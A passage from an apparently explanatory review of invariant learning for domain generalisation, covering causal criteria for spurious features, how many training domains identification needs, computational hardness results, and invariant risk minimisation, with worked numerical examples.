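| Confounded outcome | Helpfulness from the text of a review | P(Φ) | Not in general |

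Wang and Veitch tested the effect of choosing the wrong criterion by varying the label shares in the two-feature example. They used four training domains, in which colour agrees with the label 80% to 95% of the time and the share of +1 labels ranges from 10% to 90%. In the first version, the label causes the shape. The label is +1 for 25% of +1 shapes in one domain and 96% in another, so P(Y given shape) varies across domains. Invariant risk minimisation failed to discard colour. Its predictor chose +1 only when both features were +1, which is correct in 42.5% of cases in the reversed test domain. A variant that rebalances the labels used only shape and was correct 75% of the time.

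In the second version, shape causes the label, while the rates of agreement are unchanged. Invariant risk minimisation now used only shape, and the rebalanced variant output zero for every input. Which method did better therefore depended on the causal direction used to generate the data.

### Passing the test is not enough

Wang and Veitch's theorem guarantees that a counterfactually invariant representation meets the criterion that matches the causal structure, but a representation that meets the criterion may still depend on Z.

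One reason is that the criterion compares domains rather than values of Z. If nurses at every clinic use eye drops equally often and for the same kinds of patient, comparing clinics can't show whether a model depends on the drops.

Recording Z, here the lighting, would not be enough to tell whether it affects a model's result for any given patient. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) explains why using an example with one binary cause and one binary outcome. Suppose that clinics set the light at random, and that a model flags half of the patients photographed in bright light and half of those photographed in dim light. The flag is statistically independent of the lighting. The lighting might make no difference to any patient's result, or it might reverse every patient's result, with half of them flagged only in bright light and the other half only in dim light.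 Both possibilities produce the same data, as does any mixture of them, so the share of patients whose result depends on the lighting could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Fawkes and Evans prove that, in general, no set of independence conditions bounds how often a change in Z would change the output. Among models with discrete variables that satisfy the conditions, the counterfactually invariant ones have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being invariant. Real causal processes aren't drawn at random, so this isn't a good estimate of how often invariance occurs in practice. Ink, for example, really doesn't affect a digit's shape. But the result means that passing the test is, by itself, weak evidence of counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call it unavoidable with observational data, although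 they report that enforcing the matching criterion worked well in their tests on text classifiers.

Fawkes and Evans also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are those computed from variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. In the two-feature example, a function of shape is invariant because the ink doesn't affect shape. This result is harder to reconcile with the retinopathy example, because lighting affects every pixel in a photograph.

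A model that detects retinal damage can be exactly invariant to lighting only if no lighting condition ever hides the damage completely. Suppose that in nearly complete darkness, a damaged retina and a healthy one can produce identical photographs. A counterfactually invariant function must give each retina the same value in bright light as in darkness. Since the dark photographs are identical, it must also give both retinas the same value in bright light, so it can't distinguish them however clear the bright photographs are. A useful screening model could therefore only be invariant to the ordinary range of lighting, which is a weaker property than the one Wang and Veitch's theorem assumes.

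### The smallest invariant set and the largest

Other work uses invariance to find the causes of Y, and for that purpose the smallest invariant set matters more than the largest. *Invariant causal prediction* (Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen, 2016) tests every subset S of a list of variables to see whether P(Y given S) is the same in every domain. It reports only the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

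This intersection contains only direct causes of Y, provided that no domain changes how those causes produce Y. The set of all direct causes then passes the test, so it is one of the sets intersected, and the intersection excludes any variable outside it. This guarantee holds even if the domains are uninformative, but the method may then identify no causes. In the four-variable example of Gu and colleagues, all eight sets that leave out X3 are invariant. One of them is the empty set, so the intersection is empty, even though X1 and X2 are causes of Y.

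*What Environment Invariance Identifies* explains when the method finds all the direct causes of Y. Differences between the domains must disturb the direct causes enough that any set missing one fails the test, and must disturb the effects of Y, direct or indirect, enough that any set containing one fails. The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effect. The smallest is the set of direct causes, and the largest contains everything except the effects of Y.

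The larger sets pass because, in a causal graph, any other variable that Y doesn't affect adds no information about Y once we know Y's direct causes. Adding such a variable to the causes therefore leaves P(Y given S) unchanged in every domain. In the paper's simulations, which had eight variables, three of them direct causes, the test accepted between 92% and 100% of the sets made by adding one such variable to the causes, depending on the sample size.

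Intersecting the accepted sets is a cautious rule. In a harder simulation with 1,000 variables, four direct causes and a sample size of 2,000, it selected no false causes but found only 41% of the real ones on average. These figures are rough because they come from only eight simulated datasets. Someone deciding which gene to target with a drug might accept missing most of the causes to avoid a false one, but there is less reason to do so when the goal is accurate prediction.

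When both of the paper's conditions hold, the best possible prediction is the same with the smallest set as with the largest, because the extra variables are redundant. The choice of set matters when some effect of Y is also stable.

### What predicting from causes leaves out

Suppose that at every hospital, 30% of people exposed to a virus catch a disease. Exposure is the only recorded cause, and a predictor that uses it alone gives every exposed patient a 0.30 probability of having the disease. If the disease produces fever at the rates given earlier, the probability is 0.77 for an exposed patient with a fever and 0.09 for one without. Among exposed patients, the best guess is wrong 30% of the time when based on exposure alone, but 13% of the time when it also uses fever. If the fever rates are the same at every hospital, the predictor that uses both is more accurate than the one that uses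 only exposure, and just as stable.

In an anti-causal problem, restricting a predictor to direct causes can remove all the predictive information in the input. The retinal photograph contains effects of the disease but none of its direct causes, so the restricted predictor could use only the base rate. The same is true of the two-feature example when the label causes both features.

The argument for using only causes is that they are safer. A predictor based on all the direct causes of Y remains the best one using those variables unless the way they produce Y changes. Adding fever also requires assuming that the disease will keep producing fever at the same rate, which may be false if a new variant of the virus is milder.

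Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful evidence. Suppose that a lesion is visible in a photograph only if the patient has retinopathy and the nurse used eye drops. Without the drops, the lesion would not have been visible, so a function that detects lesions is not counterfactually invariant to the drops. But every patient with a visible lesion has the disease, so a model that ignored lesions would be worse at every clinic. Veitch and colleagues call an association *purely spurious* only if the rest of the input adds no information about Y once we know both the invariant part and Z. This example fails that test because, among patients who received the drops, the lesion identifies those who have the disease.

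A feature can be worth using even if its relation to the label is unstable. Suppose two hospitals use different thermometers. Those at the first register a fever in 60% of patients with the disease and those at the second in 80%, while both register one in 10% of patients without it. An exposed patient with a recorded fever then has the disease with probability 0.72 at the first hospital and 0.77 at the second, so a method that requires invariance would drop fever and keep only exposure. But if we know that a third hospital uses the same thermometers as the second, we can use fever there and give such a patient the correct probability, 0.77.

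Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, make this kind of reasoning systematic. They start from a causal graph that also marks which mechanisms may differ between which domains. Their procedure determines whether the relation between a representation and the label in the new domain can be calculated from the training domains, if necessary by combining mechanisms from different domains. In their simulation, a predictor trained on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing, and the best invariant predictor, which used a single causal feature, did better. Their own predictor, which had the advantage of being given the correct graph, used non-causal features as well and did clearly better than both as the amount of data grew.

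### Can anyone check the graph?

One objection is that nobody has verified the graph. Wang and Veitch define Z and U as unobserved, and several graphs can fit the same data, as in the original two-feature example.

Subject knowledge sometimes settles the causal direction, but the direction is easy to get wrong. The retinopathy problem is anti-causal if the label records whether the patient really has the disease. If the label is a specialist's grade of the same photograph, the photograph is a cause of the label. Poor lighting could change the grade, so lighting would also be a cause of the label and would no longer count as a spurious factor in Wang and Veitch's sense. Two datasets of identical photographs could therefore need different criteria if their labels come from different sources.

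The usual reply is that leaving out the graph doesn't avoid the assumption, because training a model to keep P(Φ) the same across domains treats the problem as if it had a confounded outcome. This can do harm if the problem is anti-causal. Wu and colleagues describe *label-flipping features*, whose correlation with the label reverses between the training data and the new domain, as colour's does in the two-feature example. A method that only matches P(Φ) may select such a feature and do worse than chance.

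Wang and Veitch complain that many researchers choose a criterion without considering the causal structure. They point to an earlier comparison in which methods that match P(Φ given Y) consistently did better than methods that match P(Φ), which they attribute to the benchmarks being anti-causal. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the results were known.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also show that working without a graph requires an assumption they call *causal mechanistic stability*. Under this assumption, the training domains and the new one share a causal graph, and any mechanism that is the same in all the training domains is also the same in the new one. In their example, a model trained on photographs of cats and dogs in a room in spring and summer has to work in autumn. If the rule for when the light is on was the same in spring and summer, we assume it still holds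 in autumn, but if it changed, we assume nothing about autumn. Together with a further assumption that links the data to the graph, this makes invariance across the training domains the right test for whether a representation can be used. However, stability is weaker knowledge than a full graph, and it would not justify using the predictor that performed best in their simulation.

This reply establishes that everyone makes a causal assumption, but not how to choose the right one. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to make the choice from data. Their method trains a representation to predict well while measuring how far it departs from each of the three criteria, and gradually puts more weight on the criterion that is easiest to satisfy. They argue that a representation can meet the right criterion without losing predictive power, but must discard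 useful information to meet a wrong one. For example, enforcing anti-causal invariance on a confounded-descendant problem may force the representation to drop the causes that determine the label. They report that the method recovered the true structure in synthetic and partly synthetic data.

The method needs domains that differ in ways that distinguish the possible causal structures. In Wang and Veitch's modified versions of the two-feature example, the label shares vary, so shape meets the anti-causal criterion in one version and the confounded-descendant criterion in the other. A shift in label shares makes prediction harder, but here it also makes it possible to identify the direction of causation. In the original example, the label shares are constant and shape meets all three criteria, so the structure can't be identified from them.

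Colour causes a more serious problem there because it meets the confounded-outcome criterion exactly and predicts better than shape in both training domains. Behnam and Wang's stated goal is to find the representation with the lowest worst-case training loss among those that meet one of the three criteria. In this example, pursuing that goal would mean choosing colour over shape, and therefore the wrong structure. P(X), P(X given Y) and P(Y given X) all differ between the two training domains, as Behnam and Wang ask, but their assumption that the three structures can be told apart fails. Knowing where the ink came from would be enough to reject colour, but a method that does without causal knowledge can't use that fact.

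## How many domains, and how much computation, does identification take?

A learner without causal knowledge has to compare domains to tell that colour is spurious and shape is not. Two domains were enough in the two-feature example, where colour was the only spurious feature. A photograph or a medical scan may have thousands of spurious features, and a learner can combine them in any proportion. The number of domains it needs depends on how many combinations it has to rule out. Even when the domains rule out every wrong combination, finding the right one can take an impractical amount of computation.

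### One more domain for each spurious direction

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, counted the domains needed when features combine linearly. In their model, the label is +1 or −1. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. Another dₑ features also depend on the label, but in a way that changes between domains. They call these dₑ features environmental rather than spurious because the label causes them, so their correlation with the label is not spurious in the statistical sense. The learner sees a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each domain.

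Suppose the environmental features are the exposure and contrast of a scan. In domain 1, exposure averages +2 for positive cases and −2 for negative ones, while contrast averages +1 and −1. In domain 2, contrast has the larger averages and exposure the smaller ones. Both features have independent Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. The best weight on such a feature, meaning the change in the log-odds of a positive label for each unit of the feature, is

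2 × (average for positive cases) / variance.

The best weight on exposure is therefore 4 in domain 1 and 2 in domain 2. The best weight on contrast is 2 in domain 1 and 4 in domain 2, so both features fail the comparison between domains. But the sum of exposure and contrast has a mean of 3 for positive cases and a variance of 2 in both domains, so its best weight is 3 in each and it passes.

The sum also predicts the label well. If half the labels are positive, its accuracy is 98% in either domain, compared with 84% for an invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Using both raises accuracy to 99%, so a learner looking for the most predictive invariant representation would keep the sum. In a new domain where exposure and contrast both reverse, the combined predictor's accuracy falls to 7%.

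A third domain can prevent this. If exposure and contrast both average 1 for positive cases there, the best weight on their sum is 2 instead of 3, and no combination of the two has the same best weight in all three domains.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that the same count holds in general. A combination of environmental features has dₑ weights, and each domain imposes one equation on them. With E domains, dₑ + 1 − E environmental directions can pass the test, provided that no domain's averages are a weighted sum of the others'. Once E exceeds dₑ, none can pass except in cases that have zero probability. Li and colleagues summarise this as roughly one additional domain for each spurious feature, and call spurious features that still pass the test pseudo-invariant.

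Thus, if an input has 20 features and four are invariant, a learner needs 17 domains. Four domains would fail to rule out 13 spurious directions. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues requires d − r + d/r domains when the input has d dimensions and the representation has r, which is 21 here. If the same 20 features generated images with 1,000 pixels, the earlier theorem would require 1,246 domains, while the newer one would still require 17.

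*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) shows a similar effect in simulations with two input variables and 200 cases per domain. In each of three examples, two sets of variables are invariant across the first two domains, but only one is invariant across all three. Adding domains also has a drawback, because each one can shrink the invariance set but never enlarge it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out that the learner may then discard useful information that only some of the domains share.

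These counts apply only to linear representations. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear representation that keeps only the invariant features for inputs near the training domains and all features for other inputs. With 100 environmental features, its predictions can differ from the ideal invariant predictor's in only about four in a million training cases, so it barely violates the training requirement. In a sufficiently different domain, it predicts like an ERM model on almost every input.

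Adding training domains does little to prevent this. Suppose the noise in each environmental feature has a variance of 1, so a typical case lies about 10 units from the average for its domain and class. By their theorem, with three training domains, the construction matches the ERM model on at least 97% of cases in a domain whose averages are 34 units from those of every training domain. With 1,000 training domains, it still matches on at least 95% of cases at a distance of 44 units. The theorem proves only that such a representation exists, and training might not find it. But it means that a learner free to use any function needs training domains that cover the whole range of possibilities, and Rosenfeld and colleagues note that ERM could be expected to do just as well with such domains.

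### Getting by with fewer domains

Even a linear requirement is hard to meet, because spurious features usually far outnumber domains. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) shows that far fewer domains are enough if the whole covariance matrix of the spurious features can vary between them. This matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. In the earlier model, the noise can grow or shrink between domains, but only by the same amount in every spurious direction. Chen and colleagues also assume that each domain's matrix contains a random part that is independent of the other domains.

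Their algorithm divides the domains into small groups. In the first round, it finds the largest set of directions whose covariances, given the label, match across the domains in one group, and discards the rest. Each later round repeats this on the remaining directions with a new group. The algorithm stops when the number of remaining directions equals the number of invariant features, and then trains a classifier on those directions.

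A rough count of equations explains why this works. With 16 spurious dimensions, choosing an eight-dimensional subspace takes 8 × 8 = 64 free numbers. The covariance matrix of eight features has 36 distinct entries, so comparing three domains imposes 2 × 36 = 72 equations, more than the free numbers can satisfy, barring coincidences. No eight-dimensional spurious part can then match, so at most seven dimensions survive. By the same count, three new domains leave at most three dimensions, another three leave at most one, and the last three leave none. The total is 12 domains instead of 17. With 1,024 spurious dimensions, it would be 30 instead of 1,025.

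The theorem itself requires more domains in each round, by logarithmic factors, because it guarantees success with high probability. Using new domains in each round matters because the surviving spurious directions are the ones that happened to match in the previous group, which gives them no advantage in a new one.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The learner must have unlimited data from each domain and know the number of invariant features in advance. The features must combine linearly, and the spurious covariances must vary at random. Not every method benefits from the richer variation. Chen and colleagues prove that when the number of domains is no larger than the number of spurious dimensions, ERM can still do worse than chance in a reversed domain, and a purely spurious direction can pass the test that invariant risk minimisation uses.

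They ran simulations with three invariant features, 32 spurious ones and 1,000 cases per domain. With 3 to 15 training domains, their algorithm had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains. In a second test, on handwritten digits with an added row of noise, they tested only the idea of matching features at several layers of a network. They did not use the full algorithm there because its matching stage isn't trained to predict the label and would not have found features informative about the digit.

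### Diversity as well as number

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* examines how different the domains have to be. The paper defines the invariance gap of a candidate subspace V as the largest expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(Y given the input's part in V) in one domain and in another. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are the same.

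The paper's main model has d input dimensions, of which k are invariant. The label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise, and the label then produces the spurious features:

X_spurious = μᵉ × Y + noise.

Here μᵉ lists the strengths of the d − k spurious features in domain e, and nothing else changes between domains. To measure which directions the domains expose, the paper adds up the differences between every pair of domains in a matrix:

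F = Σ (μᵉ − μᵉ′)(μᵉ − μᵉ′)ᵀ.

The rank of F is the number of independent directions in which the strengths differ. If the rank is d − k, the strengths differ between at least two domains along every spurious direction. The paper proves that, apart from exceptional cancellations, the invariant subspace is then the only k-dimensional subspace with zero gap. The differences between |E| domains span at most |E| − 1 independent directions, so a rank of d − k requires at least d − k + 1 domains. For d = 20 and k = 4, that is 17, the same number as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem.

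In the proof, any candidate k-dimensional subspace other than the invariant one must include part of some spurious direction. By the rank condition, two domains have different strengths along that part. The distribution of the label given the candidate then also differs between those domains, unless the parameters satisfy certain polynomial equations. This exception has zero probability for any one candidate, and the proposition assumes that it occurs for none of them.

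If μᵉ is instead the same in every domain, so is the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and every subspace has zero gap. More data can't help, because every domain provides the same information. This happened earlier, when shape and colour had the same rates of agreement in every domain and all fifteen groupings passed.

Between these extremes, the paper measures diversity by a number γ. It is based on how far the average of each spurious feature, given the invariant ones, moves between domains, and it uses the feature that moves most. A large γ doesn't guarantee that the domains expose every spurious direction, as an example with two spurious features shows:

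| Strengths in the three domains | γ | F | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | 2 | [6, 0; 0, 0] | 0 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1 | [2, 1; 1, 2] | 1 |

The first set of domains has the larger γ, but comparing its three domains can't expose the second feature, which has the same strength in all of them. The second set has a smaller γ but exposes every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of F measures the least exposed direction, so it is a better guide than γ.

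The requirement of 17 domains applies when any linear combination of features is a candidate. If the learner only has to pick four of 20 named variables, two domains can be enough, provided that every spurious variable's relation to the label differs between them and no coincidence hides the difference. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about analytic families needed only two domains for a similar reason, because there were finitely many groupings to rule out.

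### How much data from each domain?

With unlimited data from each domain, a learner could identify the invariant subspace from enough diverse domains. With finite samples, it also has to estimate the subspace's position. If the subspace has k of the space's d dimensions, this means estimating k(d − k) numbers, because each of the k invariant directions could be tilted towards each of the d − k spurious ones. For d = 20 and k = 4, the learner has to estimate 64 numbers.

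*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* derives a critical number of cases per domain that is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²).

With less than half the critical number, every estimator's worst-case error stays above a fixed level. With more than twice that number, some estimator's squared error shrinks in proportion to k(d − k) / (n |E| γ²), where n is the number of cases per domain.

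With 17 domains and a γ of 0.4, the formula gives 64 / (17 × 0.16), or about 23.5. If γ falls to 0.2, it gives about 94. The actual numbers of cases are these values multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so only the ratio is meaningful. Halving γ quadruples the number of cases the learner needs. The formula squares γ because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. Detecting a difference half as large requires half the error, and therefore four times as many cases.

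Doubling the number of equally diverse domains halves the number of cases needed from each, so the total stays the same. Doubling γ instead cuts the total to a quarter. A hospital network with a fixed number of labelled scans would gain more from choosing hospitals that differ than from adding similar ones.

The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least proportional to γ². This rules out cases like the first row of the table and means the rank condition must also hold. The theorem also assumes that the invariance gap grows at a regular rate as a candidate moves away from the invariant subspace, which the paper does not derive in general.

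### Measuring the effect of diversity

The paper tested the effect of computation on synthetic data with four domains and 20 variables, four of them invariant. Each method selected four variables and was scored on the share that were invariant. An exhaustive search, which evaluates all 4,845 possible sets of four, reached the target score with up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. On a fixed dataset, scores also rose steadily from simple filtering to greedy selection, beam search (which keeps several promising sets at each step) and exhaustive search. Four domains are too few for the rank condition, but the methods only had to choose among named variables, so the experiment neither contradicts the theory nor tests the count of 17.

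Another synthetic experiment changed one condition at a time. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the score from 20% to 100%. If the other settings were the paper's defaults, random selection would also score 20%. According to the theory, this change in γ reduces the required sample size by a factor of 36. The other two changes helped much less. A tenfold increase in samples raised the score from 70% to 100%, and a tenfold increase in the signal-to-noise ratio raised it from 75% to 93%.

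The image experiments used three datasets. In Coloured MNIST, γ was the difference in colour-flip rates between training domains. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds, with bird type as the label and background as the spurious attribute. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and spurious attribute. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on the group with the highest loss.

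| Dataset | Training method | Low diversity | High diversity | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| | Invariant risk minimisation | 61% | 84% | 23 |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% | 13 |
| | Invariant risk minimisation | 82% | 90% | 8 |
| | Group DRO | 85% | 91% | 6 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% | 16 |
| | Invariant risk minimisation | 74% | 86% | 12 |
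| | Group DRO | 79% | 87% | 8 |

Every method did better in the high-diversity setting, but this is weak evidence that diversity helps a learner compare domains. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers created "high diversity" by reducing the shared spurious bias from 0.9 to 0, which the paper describes as only an operational proxy for γ. Reducing the bias makes the shortcut less useful for fitting the training data, so even a method that ignores domains should improve. ERM ignores domains, and it gained more than the other methods on both datasets.

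The Coloured MNIST result has a similar problem. In the low-diversity setting γ is zero, so according to the theory, comparing domains gives no information about colour. Invariant risk minimisation still beat ERM by seven points there, and by only one point more when γ was 0.8. Most of its advantage must therefore have come from something other than the differences between domains, perhaps from the way its penalty constrains the network.

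The paper also compared trained models with an *oracle*, a model that receives the digits in greyscale and so can't use colour. With 500 training cases, the oracle was 82% accurate on new domains and invariant risk minimisation was 72% accurate. With 2,000 cases, the figures were 93% and 91%. The gap suggests that finding the invariant feature takes extra data, but the paper warns against overinterpreting it because the oracle has a different input. These scores also aren't comparable with the earlier ones for Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels were flipped and no rule based on shape could exceed 75% accuracy on average.

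To estimate diversity, the paper recommends training an ERM model and measuring the range, across domains, of each internal feature's correlation with the label. The median range was between 0.12 and 0.22 in the low-diversity settings and between 0.38 and 0.45 in the high-diversity ones. A low median is a reason to look for more varied domains before collecting more cases. But the median can miss important differences. If only four of 20 features are spurious, it can be close to zero even when the domains expose all four. It would also be zero in the earlier example with domains A and B, where shape and colour each kept the same correlation with the label and only their relation to each other changed.

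### Two results about computational hardness

Even when only one set of variables is invariant, a learner has to find it. Searching every subset means checking about a million sets for 20 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, note that a leading estimator needs exponentially more computation as variables are added, because it solves a separate problem for every subset.

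Gu and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do so in general unless P = NP. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP contains those for which they can check a proposed solution. Researchers suspect the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

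In the problem Gu and colleagues study, the learner receives the exact covariances of all the variables in two domains, so there is no sampling error. It has to decide whether an invariant set exists, meaning a set of variables with the same best linear coefficients in both domains, at least one of them nonzero. Checking a proposed set takes only two regressions. To show that deciding whether one exists is hard, Gu and colleagues translate 3SAT logic puzzles into this problem. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The translation gives every solution of the puzzle its own invariant set. A fast test for whether an invariant set exists would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly, and therefore every other problem in NP.

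The problem stays hard when a maximum invariant set exists, although this part of the proof uses a randomised reduction. It also stays hard when the predictions from every non-invariant set differ clearly between the two domains. Diversity therefore lowers the amount of data a learner needs, but the problem is still computationally hard in the worst case.

Selecting the best small set of variables in ordinary regression is also NP-hard, but a fast approximate method can still predict reasonably well in that setting. Gu and colleagues show that this isn't generally true for invariant prediction. Unless P = NP, the error of any fast method can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the data grow.

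*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reaches a different hardness result from a stronger assumption. It starts with a set of inputs Z in which the label depends on one hidden combination of a few variables. It assumes that a polynomial number of samples is enough to find this combination by exhaustive search, but that no fast algorithm can find even an approximation to it. The construction then adds one spurious feature,

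W = μᵉ × Y + noise,

with a different strength in each of at least two domains. The invariant subspace is the hidden combination, so k = 1. A fast algorithm that recovered it approximately would contradict the assumption.

The assumption is similar in spirit to the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of points in a random network that are all connected to one another. The paper doesn't claim that the assumption follows directly from existing results about that problem. Some similar-looking versions of sparse recovery are easy. For example, if each relevant variable correlates strongly enough with the label, measuring those correlations is enough to find the relevant variables.

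| | Gu and colleagues | *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner receives | Exact covariances from two domains | Samples from two or more domains |
| What it has to do | Decide whether a useful invariant set exists | Approximately recover the invariant direction |
| What the proof assumes | P ≠ NP | A sparse-recovery problem has no fast solution |
| Where the difficulty lies | In the requirement of invariance | In finding a direction that predicts the label |

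The last row shows the most important difference. In Gu and colleagues' problem, the best linear predictor in either domain is quick to compute, and the difficulty comes from requiring the same coefficients in both. In the other construction, the spurious feature is easy to find, because W is the only variable whose covariance with the label differs between domains. Once we drop W, the remaining prediction problem would be just as hard with a single domain. The result therefore shows that learning an invariant predictor can be hard, but the difficulty in this construction doesn't come from removing the spurious feature.

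### When the search is easier

Both results concern specially constructed problems, and real data may have structure that makes the search much easier. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes four such structures, one of which is sparsity. If at most four variables are invariant, a learner needs to test only sets of up to four. With 200 variables, there are about 65 million sets of exactly four, which is feasible to test, compared with about 10⁶⁰ subsets of all sizes.

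Another is *spectral separation*, where the eigenvalues of a matrix of contrasts between domains fall into two well-separated groups, one for invariant directions and one for spurious ones. The learner can then calculate this matrix and find the subspace with standard linear algebra, without searching.

In a simpler case, every spurious feature changes an easily measured statistic. In the two-feature example, the correlation between colour and the label falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the correlation between shape and the label stays at 0.5, so screening the features one at a time identifies colour as spurious. The number of cases this requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The paper suggests that Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly fit this case, and that the subtler shifts in DomainBed may not. If so, success on the first three is weak evidence of success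 on harder problems.

In the remaining structure, invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each domain, which also lets a learner test features separately. Separate tests still fail when invariant features depend on one another, as in the earlier linear example, where X1 and X2 were each unstable alone but stable together.

Gu and colleagues limit the computation directly, with a regression that penalises each variable according to how much including it could change the predictions between domains. One setting controls how much computation goes into the penalties. At a low setting, the method recovers the invariant coefficients if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. At the highest setting, it no longer needs that structure, but the computation grows exponentially again.

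Knight and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each variable with a number between 0 and 1. Their algorithm alternates between adjusting these numbers and the coefficients, so it doesn't have to test every subset of variables. The objective can have several local minima, so the algorithm may not find the best solution. An analyst who already knows that certain variables are invariant can fix their inclusion at 1, which improved the estimates in their simulations. Causal knowledge can thus reduce the computation as well as the number of domains.

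### What the identification theorems share

In all these theorems, identification requires every wrong candidate to behave differently in at least two domains. For a linear model, *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* explicitly requires that leaving out an invariant variable or adding a spurious one must break invariance, and that the two errors must never cancel exactly. The paper also specifies what has to differ between domains.

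If a set leaves out some invariant variables, their contribution to the label becomes part of the unexplained variation. The omission therefore makes predictions unstable only if the mean or variance of that contribution differs between two domains. For example, if an omitted variable has a coefficient of 2, its contribution has a variance of 4 in a domain where the variable's variance is 1, and 6 where it is 1.5. If the variable had the same mean and variance in every domain, leaving it out would make predictions worse but not unstable.

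For a set that contains all the invariant variables and some spurious ones, the condition is that the sum of α²/σ² over the spurious variables differs between two domains. Here α is a spurious variable's strength and σ² is the variance of its noise.

The other theorems deal mainly with added spurious features. They exclude incomplete sets in other ways, so they don't require omissions to cause instability. The rank condition compares only subspaces of the correct dimension k, and Chen and colleagues keep as many matching directions as possible. Rosenfeld and colleagues choose the candidate with the lowest loss, which is safe only when there are enough domains to expose every spurious direction.

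The condition on added variables is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the label is continuous, and exposure and contrast have strengths of 2 and 1 in one domain and 1 and 2 in another, with a noise variance of 1. The sum of α²/σ² is 5 in both domains, so the condition fails. But the best coefficients on exposure and contrast differ between the domains, so comparing the full relation would still reject the pair.

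An analyst can't check these conditions directly, because they refer to the invariant set that the analyst is trying to find. But the analyst can count how many candidate sets are both predictive and stable across the domains. If there are several, and they give different predictions for new cases, the domains are not enough to identify the invariant set. The most useful domain to add would be one where those predictions differ.

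## How do methods that are given domain labels remove shortcuts?

A model must still be trained to ignore spurious features, even when the domains expose all of them. Most methods for this use *domain labels*, which record the domain each training case came from. The methods compare different quantities between domains, so they differ in which features they treat as spurious.

### Invariant risk minimisation

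*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, treats a feature as spurious if the best way to predict the label from it changes between the training domains. It trains a representation Φ and a classifier w together by solving a problem with two levels:

minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where, in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ may have a lower risk than w.

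The inner level, the requirement on w, rules out representations that need a different classifier in each domain. The outer level selects the most accurate predictor that remains.

In the two-feature example, the best predictor from shape outputs ±0.5 in both training domains, so shape passes. Colour fails because its best predictor outputs ±0.8 in the first domain and ±0.6 in the second. The two features together also fail, because the best output when both are +1 is 0.93 in one domain and 0.85 in the other. This leaves the shape predictor and the predictor that always outputs zero, and IRM selects the shape predictor because its loss is lower.

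Solving this problem for a neural network is difficult, because checking a single representation means finding the best classifier for it in every domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called *IRMv1*. The network outputs a number φ(x), and the classifier only multiplies that number by w, which stays fixed at 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in a domain, changing it slightly can't reduce the risk, so the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero. IRMv1 adds the square of this derivative to the training loss as a penalty:

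Σ [Rᵉ(φ) + λ × (derivative of Rᵉ(w·φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²].

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the squared loss ½(w·φ − Y)², the derivative is the average of φ² − φY, which is easy to calculate for the two-feature example.

| Predictor | Derivative in domain 1 | Derivative in domain 2 | Average training loss | Loss in the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, output ±0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
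| Colour, output ±0.7 | −0.07 | +0.07 | 0.255 | 1.305 |
| ERM, using both | −0.042 | +0.042 | 0.218 | 0.985 |

A negative derivative means that larger outputs would reduce the domain's loss, and a positive one means that smaller outputs would. For colour, the loss is lowest at outputs of 0.8 in the first domain and 0.6 in the second, so no compromise between the two brings both derivatives to zero.

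The penalties are small, however, so λ has to be large to compensate. The ERM predictor has a lower IRMv1 objective than the shape predictor until λ reaches about 87. Even above that value, the best predictor still uses colour a little, because adding a small weight on colour to the shape predictor reduces the loss in proportion to the weight, while the penalty grows only with the square of the weight.

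We can't make λ very large either, because IRMv1 then behaves like the idealised method, which always output zero in the earlier example with sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

### A penalty that accepts colour

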